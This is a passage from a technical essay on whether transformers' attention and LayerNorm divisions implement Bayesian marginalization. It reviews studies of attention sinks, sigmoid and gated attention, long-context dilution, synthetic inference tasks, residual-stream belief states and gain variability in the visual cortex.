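Here $s_0$ is the log joint probability of the query and the "none of these" hypothesis, up to the constant that all scores share. The value $v_0$ is the average of the needed information under that hypothesis. If the default is to change nothing, $v_0$ is zero.

Gu and colleagues gave each head in a small model a way to add nothing to its output, using an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The first-token sinks disappeared, the extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, and the loss barely changed. When they instead fixed the extra value at a large vector, so that attending to the key would change the head's output substantially, the sinks moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that heads need an option that adds nothing.

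The evidence that the sink's weight is a probability is weaker. In the same study, stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, raised the share of heads with sinks from 15% to 41%, although the texts were the same and so contained relevant tokens just as often. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on contexts of 128 tokens, and many in models trained on longer ones. A longer context is more likely to contain something relevant, so if the sink's weight were the probability that no token is relevant, it should fall, if anything. But a longer context also has more irrelevant tokens, each of which takes some weight, so a head needs a stronger sink to keep its output near zero.

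*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that some sinks in vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image, add nearly the same vector to every token. These sinks had values of ordinary length, and setting those values to zero changed the later layers substantially. For other sinks, setting the value to zero made little difference, as the "none of these" reading predicts if the default is zero.

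The second group is compatible with the repair because $v_0$ does not have to be zero. If no token is the source, the best estimate is the average of the needed information in such cases. Fesser and colleagues found that swapping in the sink value from another image had much less effect than swapping in an ordinary token's value. The sinks they tested therefore contributed a nearly constant value, which could be a non-zero default. Both groups work as the repair requires, but a head can use an off switch without its weight matching the probability that no token is relevant.

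### One relevant token, two or none

Even with a "none of these" option, a softmax over tokens treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, so at most one token can be the source. This assumption suits a pronoun with one antecedent, but not a question whose answer depends on two facts in different sentences.

Suppose a context has three tokens, each with value 1, representing one unit of evidence for some answer. A token's evidence should count only if the token is relevant, so the correct output is the number of relevant tokens. Relevant tokens have scores of 3 and irrelevant ones have scores of −3. The table compares softmax with two alternatives. The first adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a "none of these" option with a score and value of zero. The second, sigmoid attention, computes each weight separately as $a_j = 1/(1+e^{-(s_j+b)})$, here with $b=0$.

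| Relevant tokens | Right output | Softmax | Softmax with added constant | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Two | 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Softmax weights always add up to 1, however many tokens are relevant. If two of three tokens are relevant, each of those two gets a weight of 0.5, the same as if only one were relevant and it was equally likely to be either. If none are relevant, each of the three gets 0.33. The added constant fixes the case with no relevant tokens but not the case with two. A transformer can partly work around this with several heads that each pick out a different token.

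Sigmoid weights can be probabilities too. If each token is relevant or irrelevant independently of the others, its posterior probability of being relevant is the sigmoid of its prior log odds plus its log likelihood ratio, which correspond to $b$ and $s_j$ respectively. Three such weights can add up to 1.95 because each is the probability of a separate event, whereas a posterior over one source must sum to 1.

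### Training without the constraint

To test whether the division itself causes sinks, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters, on 5 billion tokens. The table includes their results and those from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For sigmoid attention without division, Gu and colleagues rescaled the weights to add up to one before measuring sinks.

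| Replacement for standard softmax | Parameters | Prediction error, standard → changed | First-token sink, standard → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid without division | 60 million | Loss 3.73 → 3.70 | 18% → 0.4% of heads |
| Sigmoid divided by its sum | 60 million | Loss 3.73 → 3.74 | 18% → 30% of heads |
| Sigmoid without division | 1 billion | Loss 3.07 → 3.10 | 45% → 2.5% of heads |
| Softmax followed by a gate | 15 billion | Perplexity 6.03 → 5.76 | 47% → 5% of attention |

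The first two rows differ only in the division, and attention sinks appear only in the row that includes it. At a billion parameters, the sigmoid model predicted text slightly worse than the softmax model.

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, scaled sigmoid attention to 7 billion parameters. They set $b = -\log n$ for a context of $n$ tokens, to stop the output from growing with $n$. In the yes-or-no reading, this gives each token prior odds of 1 to $n$ of being relevant, so the expected number of relevant tokens is about one at any length. With a billion parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, sigmoid averaged 49.5% on a set of language benchmarks, against 49.4% for softmax. With 4,096 tokens, training became slightly unstable and sigmoid fell behind, at 48.2% against 49.2%. An extra normalization layer after attention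 solved the problem. With this layer in both models, sigmoid scored 50.2% against 49.4% at a billion parameters, and 59.6% against 59.0% at 7 billion. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) also reports that sigmoid's results were comparable to or better than softmax's on most benchmarks for a billion-parameter model.

The extra layer complicates the comparison because it also divides the attention output, which removes the output's overall size. In the three-token example, size was the only difference between one relevant token and two. The successful 7-billion-parameter model therefore has no division over tokens but has an extra one over features.

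The evidence for the added constant is more mixed. Xiao and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters with and without it. The model with the constant still needed several initial tokens to reach its best perplexity of about 18.0, roughly the same as the standard model's. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text needed only that token, possibly because a token's score can depend on the query, whereas the constant gives "none of these" the same score for every query. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a more flexible version, in which each head learns its own constant. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, so the idea is practical at scale, though this doesn't show how much it helps.

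Qiu and colleagues kept the softmax and multiplied each head's output by a gate, a sigmoid function of the current token's vector. The weights still add up to one, but the head can shrink its output without a sink. The average gate value was 0.12 in the model in the table, which uses about 2.5 billion of its parameters for each token. When they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer approach zero, the first token's share of attention returned to 45%.

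When a gate multiplies all of a head's attention weights by one number, that number can naturally be read as the probability that any token is relevant, and the weights as the posterior over which one. Qiu and colleagues tested this version too, and it reduced the first token's share of attention to 7%. But a true posterior for "some token is relevant" would depend on how well the keys match the query, and the gate does not receive those scores. Its only input is the current token's vector, as computed by earlier layers.

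Relaxing the sum is not the only reason perplexity improves. Qiu and colleagues also applied RMSNorm to each head's output, with no gate, and perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.85. They attribute part of the gate's benefit to the nonlinearity it adds between two matrices that would otherwise act as a single matrix.

These results count against the claim that good prediction requires weights that add up to one. Softmax models may still use the constraint, because a network trained with it can come to depend on its consequences. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with an opening marker fixed in first place, and over 90% of its heads had sinks. Removing the marker after training eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. However, Sun and colleagues suppressed sinks by changing how they trained a model, without making its predictions worse.

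### More tokens, less weight for each

Because the weights sum to 1, a relevant token also loses weight as the context grows. If its score is 5 higher than every other token's, its weight among $n$ tokens is $e^5/(e^5 + n - 1)$, as in the middle column of the table.

| Context tokens | Standard softmax | Scores multiplied by $\log n/\log 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
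| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.77 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution eventually affects every softmax head in a network of attention and feed-forward layers with a fixed vocabulary. A fixed vocabulary limits how far apart the scores can be, so enough lower-scoring tokens will together outweigh the highest-scoring one. *LaPA²* (2025) measured attention to a fixed prefix in long generated texts and found that it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length.

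Dilution alone does not contradict the posterior reading. A lead of 5 means the query is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable if this token is the source as it is if another given token is. With 10,000 candidates that were equally probable beforehand, that evidence is too weak to identify the source, and 0.015 is the correct posterior. Dilution becomes an error when the match is stronger evidence than the scores can express, as when a long name in the question appears exactly once in the context.

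The usual remedy for dilution fits less well with reading attention weights as posterior probabilities. Scalable-Softmax multiplies the scores by $\log n$ and a tuned constant, as in the last column of the table. In the Gaussian model of attention, multiplying the scores corresponds to a more precise query, but adding unrelated tokens to the context does not make the query more precise. A prior that favoured recent tokens would limit dilution without changing the strength of the evidence, but it would miss distant sources.

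*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dilution for failures to find documents in contexts of up to a million tokens. It tests scaling the attention scores by a factor that depends on context length, and shortlisting documents so that the rest are left out of the softmax. Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the right scaling depends on how many competitors score close to the best match. Earlier theories proposed multipliers that grow as $\sqrt{\log n}$, $\log n$ or $(\log n)^2$, and each suits a different distribution of scores. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads also need different multipliers.

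Sharpening the attention weights of a trained model can make its answers worse. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that increasing the score multiplier in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had this effect at every proportion of misleading passages tested, even though the relevant passage had the highest scores. The model had learned to use the weights that its original multiplier produced.

Gating helped more when Qiu and colleagues extended the context of trained models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they encode position. Before the extension, the gated and standard models scored almost the same on a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After it, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the standard model scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the changed position encoding, while gates depend on it less.

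## Synthetic tasks that test whether transformers marginalize

As the AAB example showed, a transformer can marginalize even if its attention weights are not a posterior. Researchers test whether it does by training small transformers on artificial data for which they can calculate the exact posterior. A simple example is an unreliable sensor, where the exact posterior clearly differs from a plug-in estimate.

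Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sensor reads it three times. The sensor is equally likely to be reliable, so that each reading is right 90% of the time, or useless, so that each reading is random. All three readings are 1. A reliable sensor gives this result with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ if the bit is 1 and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ if it is 0. A useless sensor gives it with probability 0.125 in both cases. Averaging over the sensor gives

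$$P(\text{bit}=1 \mid 1,1,1) = \frac{0.729+0.125}{0.729+0.001+0.125+0.125} = 0.87$$

The matching readings raise the probability that the sensor is reliable to 0.74. A plug-in estimate treats the sensor as certainly reliable, so it gives a probability of 0.729/0.730, or 0.999, that the readings are correct. This implies a risk of error of about 1 in 700, but the actual risk is about 1 in 8.

| Readings | Probability that the sensor is reliable | Exact probability that the bit is 1 | Plug-in estimate |
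|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.988 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.999 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.9998 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The plug-in estimate is too confident in the first three rows and not confident enough in the last, where it assumes the sensor is useless. A network therefore can't get the exact answers by computing the plug-in estimate and always reducing its confidence. Plugging in the sensor's average accuracy is milder but doesn't work either. After three ones, that average is 0.80, which gives an estimate of 0.98.

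Transformers learn by predicting the next token, and the two methods also give different predictions for it. After three ones, the exact probability that a fourth reading is 1 is 0.80, while the plug-in estimate is 0.90.

### Tracking a hidden state

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built several tasks with known posteriors, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In one, every sequence comes from a new one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves. The network sees some inputs with their outputs and has to predict the output for another input. The exact answer averages over all the mappings that fit, but by symmetry every unused output is equally probable, so the network only has to keep track of which outputs have already appeared.

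Another task requires a real sum. A system moves at random between five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step. A header at the start of each sequence describes the transition probabilities $T$ and the emission probabilities $E$, which are new every time, so the network can't memorize them. Let $b_{t-1}(i)$ be the posterior probability of state $i$ at the previous step. After the new symbol $o_t$, the posterior probability of state $j$ is

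$$b_t(j) \propto E_j(o_t)\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $E_j(o_t)$ is the probability that state $j$ emits the symbol. The sum marginalizes over the previous state, as the neural model of tracking did over an object's old position. Suppose there are only two states, the system stays where it is with probability 0.9, and the first state currently has probability 0.6. Before the next symbol arrives, the first state should have probability $0.6\times0.9 + 0.4\times0.1 = 0.58$. An observer who assumed that the system was in the first state would say 0.9.

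Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.67 million parameters on the mappings and another with 2.68 million on the hidden states. They mainly measured the difference in entropy between each transformer's prediction and the exact distribution. It averaged 0.003 bits for the mappings and 0.000075 bits for the hidden states.

Different distributions can have the same entropy, so they also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.0001 nats for the hidden states. They report an average total variation distance of 0.018 for the hidden states, which is inconsistent with that divergence, since it allows at most about 0.007. The paper also describes the network's target as the next symbol in one place and as the hidden state in another. Predicting either requires the same sum, though training on the hidden states would reward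 the right posterior more directly.

The network made predictions at 20 positions in each training sequence. The next table shows the average entropy error in bits for sequences of that length and longer. The last row gives results for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that received the whole context at once and had about as many parameters.

| Network | 20 positions | 30 positions | 50 positions |
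|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.029 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.79 |
| MLP | 0.41 | about 0.4 | 0.40 |

The full transformer's error grows smoothly beyond the training length, with no jump at position 20. This suggests that it learned an update it can repeat, not a separate solution for each position. The version without late attention does well at the training length but fails badly on longer sequences, so repeated updating depends on the late attention layers. The result doesn't show whether those layers do the summing or only fetch the information that other layers sum.

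Evidence from probes favours the second possibility. Agarwal and colleagues trained linear probes to read the posterior's entropy from the residual stream, and compared their accuracy before and after each block. The feed-forward layers improved accuracy most, so the researchers concluded that these layers do most of the numerical updating while attention routes information. This agrees with Coppola's division of labour. But the probes read only the posterior's entropy, and a layer can make a quantity easier to read without computing it.

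They also compared the transformer with other networks, including Mamba and the LSTM, an older recurrent network. Both update a running summary of fixed size instead of attending to earlier tokens. In the recall task, the network sees pairs of symbols and later has to complete one of them.

| Network | Mappings, entropy error | Hidden states, entropy error | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
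| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

Mamba's success with hidden states shows that a network can marginalize over them without a softmax over context tokens. Its lead over the transformer is weaker evidence, because this transformer came from a different training run than the earlier one and had about 650 times its error, despite having nearly the same number of parameters. A change of settings evidently affects the error more than the choice between Mamba and a transformer.

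The MLP had layer normalization and still failed, so LayerNorm and feed-forward layers were not enough by themselves. Agarwal and colleagues did not remove normalization from a transformer, so we can't tell from their results whether LayerNorm contributes to the averaging.

A fourth task, linear regression, tests whether a network averages over a continuous unknown. The network is given six noisy examples of a linear function with three weights and predicts the output for a new input. A plug-in estimate with the best weights has the right mean but too little spread, so it typically diverges from the exact answer by roughly 0.1 nats. The transformer diverged by 0.034 nats and the MLP by 0.22, so the transformer accounted for at least part of the uncertainty about the weights.

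### Averaging over functions

In the hidden-state task, the header specified the rules. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), the network has to infer the kind of rule. For each sequence, a coin toss selects one of two classes of one-to-one mappings from the numbers 0 to 15 onto themselves. The first class contains the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number to every input and wrap around after 15. The second contains all possible one-to-one mappings, about 20 trillion. The program then draws one mapping from the selected class and shows the network pairs of inputs and outputs.

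To compare the classes, an observer has to average over the functions in each:

$$P(\text{pairs} \mid \text{class}) = \sum_f P(f \mid \text{class})\,P(\text{pairs} \mid f)$$

Two pairs that fit a rotation have probability 1/16 under the rotation class and 1/(16 × 15) under the second class. The rotation class is then 15 times as probable as the other, or 0.94 against 0.06. A third pair that fits raises the probability of the rotation class to 0.995.

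Marginalizing differs most from a plug-in estimate after a single pair, when the two classes are still equally probable. The one rotation that fits the pair has probability 0.5, and the other 0.5 is spread over more than a trillion mappings. A plug-in estimate uses only the most probable function, so it would assign probability 1 to the rotation's next output. The exact probability of that output, averaged over all the functions that fit the pair, is 0.53.

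The next table gives the average entropy error in bits for transformers with 2.8 million parameters. Unless noted otherwise, the alternative is the class of all mappings. An involution pairs up the numbers, so if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. In a 3-cycle, three numbers map to one another in a circle.

| Class to detect | Numbers as tokens | Symbols relabelled in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Involutions | 0.011 | 0.009 |
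| Involutions against 3-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Multiplication by a fixed number | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Rotations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication followed by addition | 1.11 | not reported |

For involutions, the class probability implied by the network's predictions was also within 0.004 of the exact value on average. The comparison with 3-cycles matters because neither class contains the other, so preferring the smaller class until a pair rules it out would not work.

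The result was very different for rotations when the symbols changed meaning in every sequence, even though a header specified their order. The network still excluded outputs that had already appeared, but it treated every mapping as arbitrary. In effect, it used a plug-in estimate of the class, which was wrong, and averaged correctly within that class. Increasing the network's size to 316 million parameters reduced the error only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits.

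The failures seem to come from difficulty with arithmetic. When Dalal and colleagues used arbitrary symbols but kept their meanings the same in all sequences, the error was 0.009 bits. A transformer trained only to translate symbols into numbers using the header was always right, but one that had to translate and then add was right 18.6% of the time, where guessing would give about 6%. These networks could not determine whether the pairs fitted a rotation, so they lacked the likelihood needed for averaging. The failures are therefore weak evidence that transformers cannot marginalize, but they show that the same kind of network can be nearly exact for one class of functions and far off for another.

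Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task, described in words, to five large commercial models that have since been replaced. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence accumulated, as it should. GPT-4o's entropy error was 0.60 bits, 55 times that of the small transformer trained for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's entropy error was 0.55 bits, but its implied class probability was off by 0.50 on average.

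The researchers treat only the direction of the 55-fold gap as meaningful. They had just the five most probable tokens at each step for OpenAI's models, and they estimated the distribution for the others from 20 samples. The small network had trained on exactly this kind of sequence, which was new to the large models. The prompt also specified only that the function was one-to-one, without mentioning that half of the functions were involutions, so even a perfect reasoner with a different prior would have scored poorly.

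### Beliefs in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the posterior inside the network instead of in its predictions. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A posterior over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The posteriors for different sequences form a fractal pattern in this triangle.

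A linear map from the residual stream to the triangle reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which posterior belonged to which sequence, the fitted points collapsed to the centre, so the pattern was not an artifact of the fitting. The map fit about equally well before and after the final LayerNorm, with mean squared errors of 0.0004 and 0.0003, so that LayerNorm preserves the information about the posterior over hidden states.

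In Mess3, the posterior over states and the prediction of the next symbol carry the same information. To separate them, Shai and colleagues used a second process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. In this process, different posteriors can give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between posteriors ($R^2 = 0.95$) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network kept information about hidden states that its next prediction didn't need. The researchers note that they did not test whether the network uses this information for Bayesian updating.

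Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer builds the fractal. Exact updating goes step by step, but attention handles all earlier tokens at once. It therefore starts from the average distribution $\pi$ over states and adds a separate correction for each token $z_s$, as if that token were the only evidence:

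$$\pi + \sum_{s \le d}\big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$. A token from $n$ steps ago carries less information about the current state than a recent one, because the system may have changed state since. Summing over the states the system could have passed through multiplies the correction by $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With $x = 0.15$, the factors for one, two and three steps back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The attention weights decayed with distance at this rate and hardly depended on which tokens were in the context.

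These weights contain the result of a marginalization over the states in between, but they are not a posterior over which token is relevant. Because $x$ never changes during training, the network can learn the result as a fixed number for each distance. When $x$ is above 1/3, the factor is negative for odd distances. Softmax weights can't be negative, and a network with a single head performed worse on such processes. Networks with two heads solved the problem by using one head to add and the other to subtract.

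Adding corrections is only an approximation. In the sensor task, one reading of 1 from a reliable sensor raises the probability that the bit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, a correction of 0.4. Adding the corrections for two such readings would give 1.3, which is not a probability, but the exact answer is 0.99. In the trained networks, the feed-forward layer after attention maps the sum to nearly the correct probability.

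### Changing the belief

A probe may recover a quantity from a network's activity even if that quantity doesn't affect the network's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the posterior almost perfectly, with an error of 0.0001. But when they altered the activity along the probe's directions, the network's predictions hardly changed.

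The reason lies in how least squares sets its weights. Along each independent direction of activity, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance along the direction} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, which ordinary least squares sets to zero. Suppose one direction has variance 5 and covariance 1, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.2 and 1, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, they are 0.2 and 0.01.

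Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that made interventions work best. The resulting probe decoded the posterior about 40 times less accurately, but changing the activity along its directions shifted the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule requires. The network does use its representation of the posterior, but not along the directions that let a probe decode it most accurately.

Other studies from 2026 changed beliefs in more complex settings. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) uses sequences that depend on two interacting agents. It reports that replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions close to the exact ones for the new combination of beliefs, and that partial replacements had intermediate effects. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six pretrained language models sequences from 40 hidden processes,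 without training them further. Linear probes recovered the posterior with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting the right belief kept predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse.

The posterior was often easier to recover from the language models' middle layers than their final predictions would suggest, so part of the information didn't reach the output. For a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens.

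### A LayerNorm that counts evidence

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) come closest to testing one of the divisions directly, in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 45 transformers, with 4,051 parameters each, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token shows the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two show the values of its effects. Each effect matches the cause with a probability $p$ of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of symbols used.

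Predicting one effect from the other requires marginalizing over the cause. If $p = 0.8$ and the first effect is plus, the cause is plus with probability 0.8, and the second effect is plus with probability $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$. A plug-in estimate that assumes the cause is plus gives 0.8. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the residual stream that represents the belief about the cause. When they changed the activity along it, the predictions for the cause and for the other effect shifted together according to Bayes' rule.

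The final LayerNorm helps when both effects are known. Two plus effects should double the log odds of the cause compared with one, which for $p = 0.8$ raises its probability from 0.80 to 0.94. But attention in these networks roughly averages the two tokens with weights that depend only on position, so the belief direction records which way the evidence points but has the same value after two agreeing effects as after one.

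The rest of the vector contains the amount. Part of it identifies which of the three variables have appeared. The vectors for the three variables sum to zero when measured relative to their mean, so the average of any two is half as long as the third. If this part made up nearly the whole vector, the LayerNorm divisor would be half as large after two effects as after one, and the belief would be twice as strong. In the trained networks, the smaller divisor produced most of the increase and other components produced the rest.

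Mohammadpour and Franke also left one case out of each network's training: predicting a particular cause from both of its effects. In the omitted case, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the log odds fell short of the right value. In these networks, then, the length of the vector carries information that LayerNorm's division converts into confidence.

### Freezing one division at a time

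These results reach different senses of "implements", and few of them concern a division directly.

| Study | Strongest sense reached | Evidence about a division |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Behavioural | Long sequences require late attention |
| Dalal and colleagues | Behavioural, except where the task needs harder arithmetic | None |
| Shai and colleagues | Short of causal, because they decoded the posterior without changing it | The posterior survives the final LayerNorm |
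| Piotrowski and colleagues | Formal, with a close match to the learned weights | Attention weights follow distance, not relevance |
| Emneby and colleagues | Causal, for the step from belief to prediction | None |
| Mohammadpour and Franke | Causal, for the belief about the cause | The LayerNorm divisor strengthens the belief |

An experiment that links a particular division to a particular marginalization is still missing. The sensor task could be adapted for this by starting each sequence with a token that labels the sensor reliable, useless or unknown. When the label is "reliable" or "useless", there is nothing to average over, and the plug-in estimate is exact. The same sensor would later read a second bit, which gives the network a reason to track the sensor's reliability. After an unknown sensor has read the first bit as 1 three times, a single reading of 1 for the second bit should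 give a probability of 0.80 that the second bit is 1, compared with 0.70 for an unknown sensor with no earlier readings.

The experimenter would first look for the network's probability that the sensor is reliable, choosing the probe by the effect of interventions, as Emneby and colleagues recommend. An untrained transformer could serve as a comparison, as it does in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a benchmark for such methods. The experimenter would then change only this probability after three ones. If the network averages, its answer should rise linearly from 0.50 when the sensor is certainly useless, through 0.75 at even odds, to 0.999 when it is certainly reliable. If the network uses a plug-in estimate, its answer should stay near 0.50, then jump to 0.999 once the sensor is more likely to be reliable than useless.

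The last step tests whether the divisions in attention and LayerNorm do the averaging. The experimenter would run the network twice on the same readings, once with an unknown sensor and once with the likelier sensor announced, and copy only the attention weights from the second run into the first. A separate test would copy only the LayerNorm divisors. If the copied component is responsible for the averaging, the answer should change from 0.87 to 0.999 after three ones, and from 0.61 to 0.50 after 1, 1, 0. A component that matters to the network for other reasons would be unlikely to produce both changes. If the answers stay exact with both kinds of division frozen, the averaging must happen in the feed-forward layers or the final softmax. Training a normalization-free transformer on the same task would further test the role of LayerNorm.

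Even a positive result could mislead, because a feed-forward layer might do the averaging and store the resulting confidence in the length of the residual vector, and the final LayerNorm would then only pass it on. To rule this out, the experimenter could freeze the divisor and check whether earlier layers already contain the exact answer in another form.

Existing results suggest that freezing the attention weights should change little in the networks of Piotrowski and colleagues and of Mohammadpour and Franke, where those weights depend almost entirely on position. They also suggest that holding the final LayerNorm divisor at its value after one effect should pull the probability of the cause after two agreeing effects from 0.94 back towards 0.80. That would be causal evidence that a division accumulates evidence, which exact inference does by multiplying likelihoods, not by summing over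 an unknown. Predicting one effect from the other does require a sum over the cause, but this sum involves the same $p$ whenever the same symbols appear, so fixed weights can compute it. In the sensor task, the right weight for a reading depends on the other readings, so a network has to compute it anew for each sequence.

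## Activity level as certainty, and what layer normalization does to it

In the networks that Mohammadpour and Franke trained, a shorter residual vector led to a more confident prediction, because LayerNorm divided by a smaller number. In a linear PPC, by contrast, doubling a population's activity doubles the precision it encodes.

Ma and colleagues illustrate why precision matters with a hiker who wants to jump over a brook. The hiker's best estimates are that they can jump 2 metres and that the brook is 1.9 metres wide, so judging by these alone, they should jump. But if the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the hiker has only a 56% chance of getting across. With the same best estimates and standard deviations a tenth as large, the chance would be 94%.

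### Firing rates and certainty in the cortex

A prior is also a distribution, so Ma and colleagues predicted from their theory that neurons encoding it should fire before the stimulus appears, and fire more when their preferred location becomes more probable. Earlier recordings from a parietal area and the superior colliculus show this. But they only weakly support a linear PPC, because neurons whose rates were proportional to probability itself would also fire more.

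Varying contrast is a more direct test, because it changes certainty about a stimulus without changing the stimulus itself. Goris and colleagues describe how responses in the primary visual cortex (V1) grow faster than contrast when contrast is very low, then more slowly than contrast, and may eventually level off. The theory requires gain to be proportional to precision, not to contrast, so these responses do not refute it, and a proper test would also have to measure precision.

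*Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2020) used recordings from V1 and the neighbouring area V2 in anaesthetized macaques. Each stimulus was a mixture of nine drifting gratings. The researchers made its orientation less certain either by lowering the contrast or by spreading the gratings over a wider range of orientations. They estimated the Fisher information from each neuron's responses. The inverse of the Fisher information is the Cramér–Rao bound on the variance of an orientation estimate.

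In one example neuron, reducing the contrast from 100% to 33% roughly halved the average response, but the information fell from 7.03 to 2.46, a factor of 2.9. If gain were proportional to precision, the information should also have roughly halved.

Extra variability can explain the difference. Hénaff and colleagues model each spike count as a Poisson count whose rate is multiplied by a gain that fluctuates between presentations. If the average count is $\lambda$ and the fluctuating gain has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_G$, the variance of the count is

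$$\lambda + \sigma_G^2\lambda^2$$

For this neuron, $\sigma_G$ was 0.10 at high contrast and 0.25 at low contrast. Suppose the neuron fired 20 spikes at high contrast and 10 at low. The variances would then be 24 and about 16. If the tuning curve keeps its shape, its slope halves. Information is roughly the squared slope divided by the variance, so it falls by a factor of 2.7. This is close to the measured factor of 2.9, whereas pure Poisson noise would give 2.

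Average gain variability rose with average orientation uncertainty across the ten combinations of contrast and spread (correlation 0.80). For individual neurons, the median correlation was 0.49. Neurons whose gain variability responded strongly to low contrast also tended to respond strongly to wide spread, so gain variability seems to track uncertainty in general rather than one particular cause of it. In V2, where neurons are selective for texture, gain variability was higher for images without a distinct texture. V1 neurons, which lack this selectivity, showed no such effect.

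Hénaff and colleagues conclude that a code based only on average responses can't fully account for how the cortex represents uncertainty. How serious this is for the linear PPC depends on whether neurons fluctuate together. If one fluctuating gain multiplied the whole population, the linear PPC would remain exact, because its posterior does not depend on knowing the gain. Separate fluctuations in each neuron make it inexact, because a spike from a neuron whose gain happens to be high should count for less. Even so, the less certain stimuli generally evoked weaker average responses, as the theory predicts.

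Divisive normalization may produce the variability. When Hénaff and colleagues added noise with standard deviation $\sigma_N$ to the denominator of a normalization model, they obtained

$$\sigma_G \approx \frac{\sigma_N\,p}{\beta + \sum_j g_j}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, $g_j$ are the drives in the pool and $p$ is an exponent applied after the division. When the pooled drive is large compared with $\beta$, doubling every drive hardly changes the average response but roughly halves the gain variability. The division therefore moves the common factor from the average to the variability. After the researchers had fitted $\sigma_N$ to the high-contrast data alone, the model predicted the increase at low contrast.

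This form of uncertainty is harder to read quickly than a firing rate. The fluctuations were slow in 85.5% of comparisons, so a neuron effectively has a single gain value during a brief look at a stimulus, and estimating the uncertainty requires comparing many neurons. In a simulated population of 250 neurons, such a readout predicted the size of the orientation errors almost perfectly.

Because the macaques were anaesthetized, we cannot tell from these data whether an animal uses the information. Hénaff and colleagues cite an experiment that addresses this question, in which Walker and colleagues decoded orientation uncertainty from V1 populations trial by trial and found that it informed the animals' choices. This is good evidence that visual cortex represents uncertainty in a usable form. But the decoder assumed no particular code and could use any pattern of activity, so the experiment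 leaves open whether the gain is what matters.

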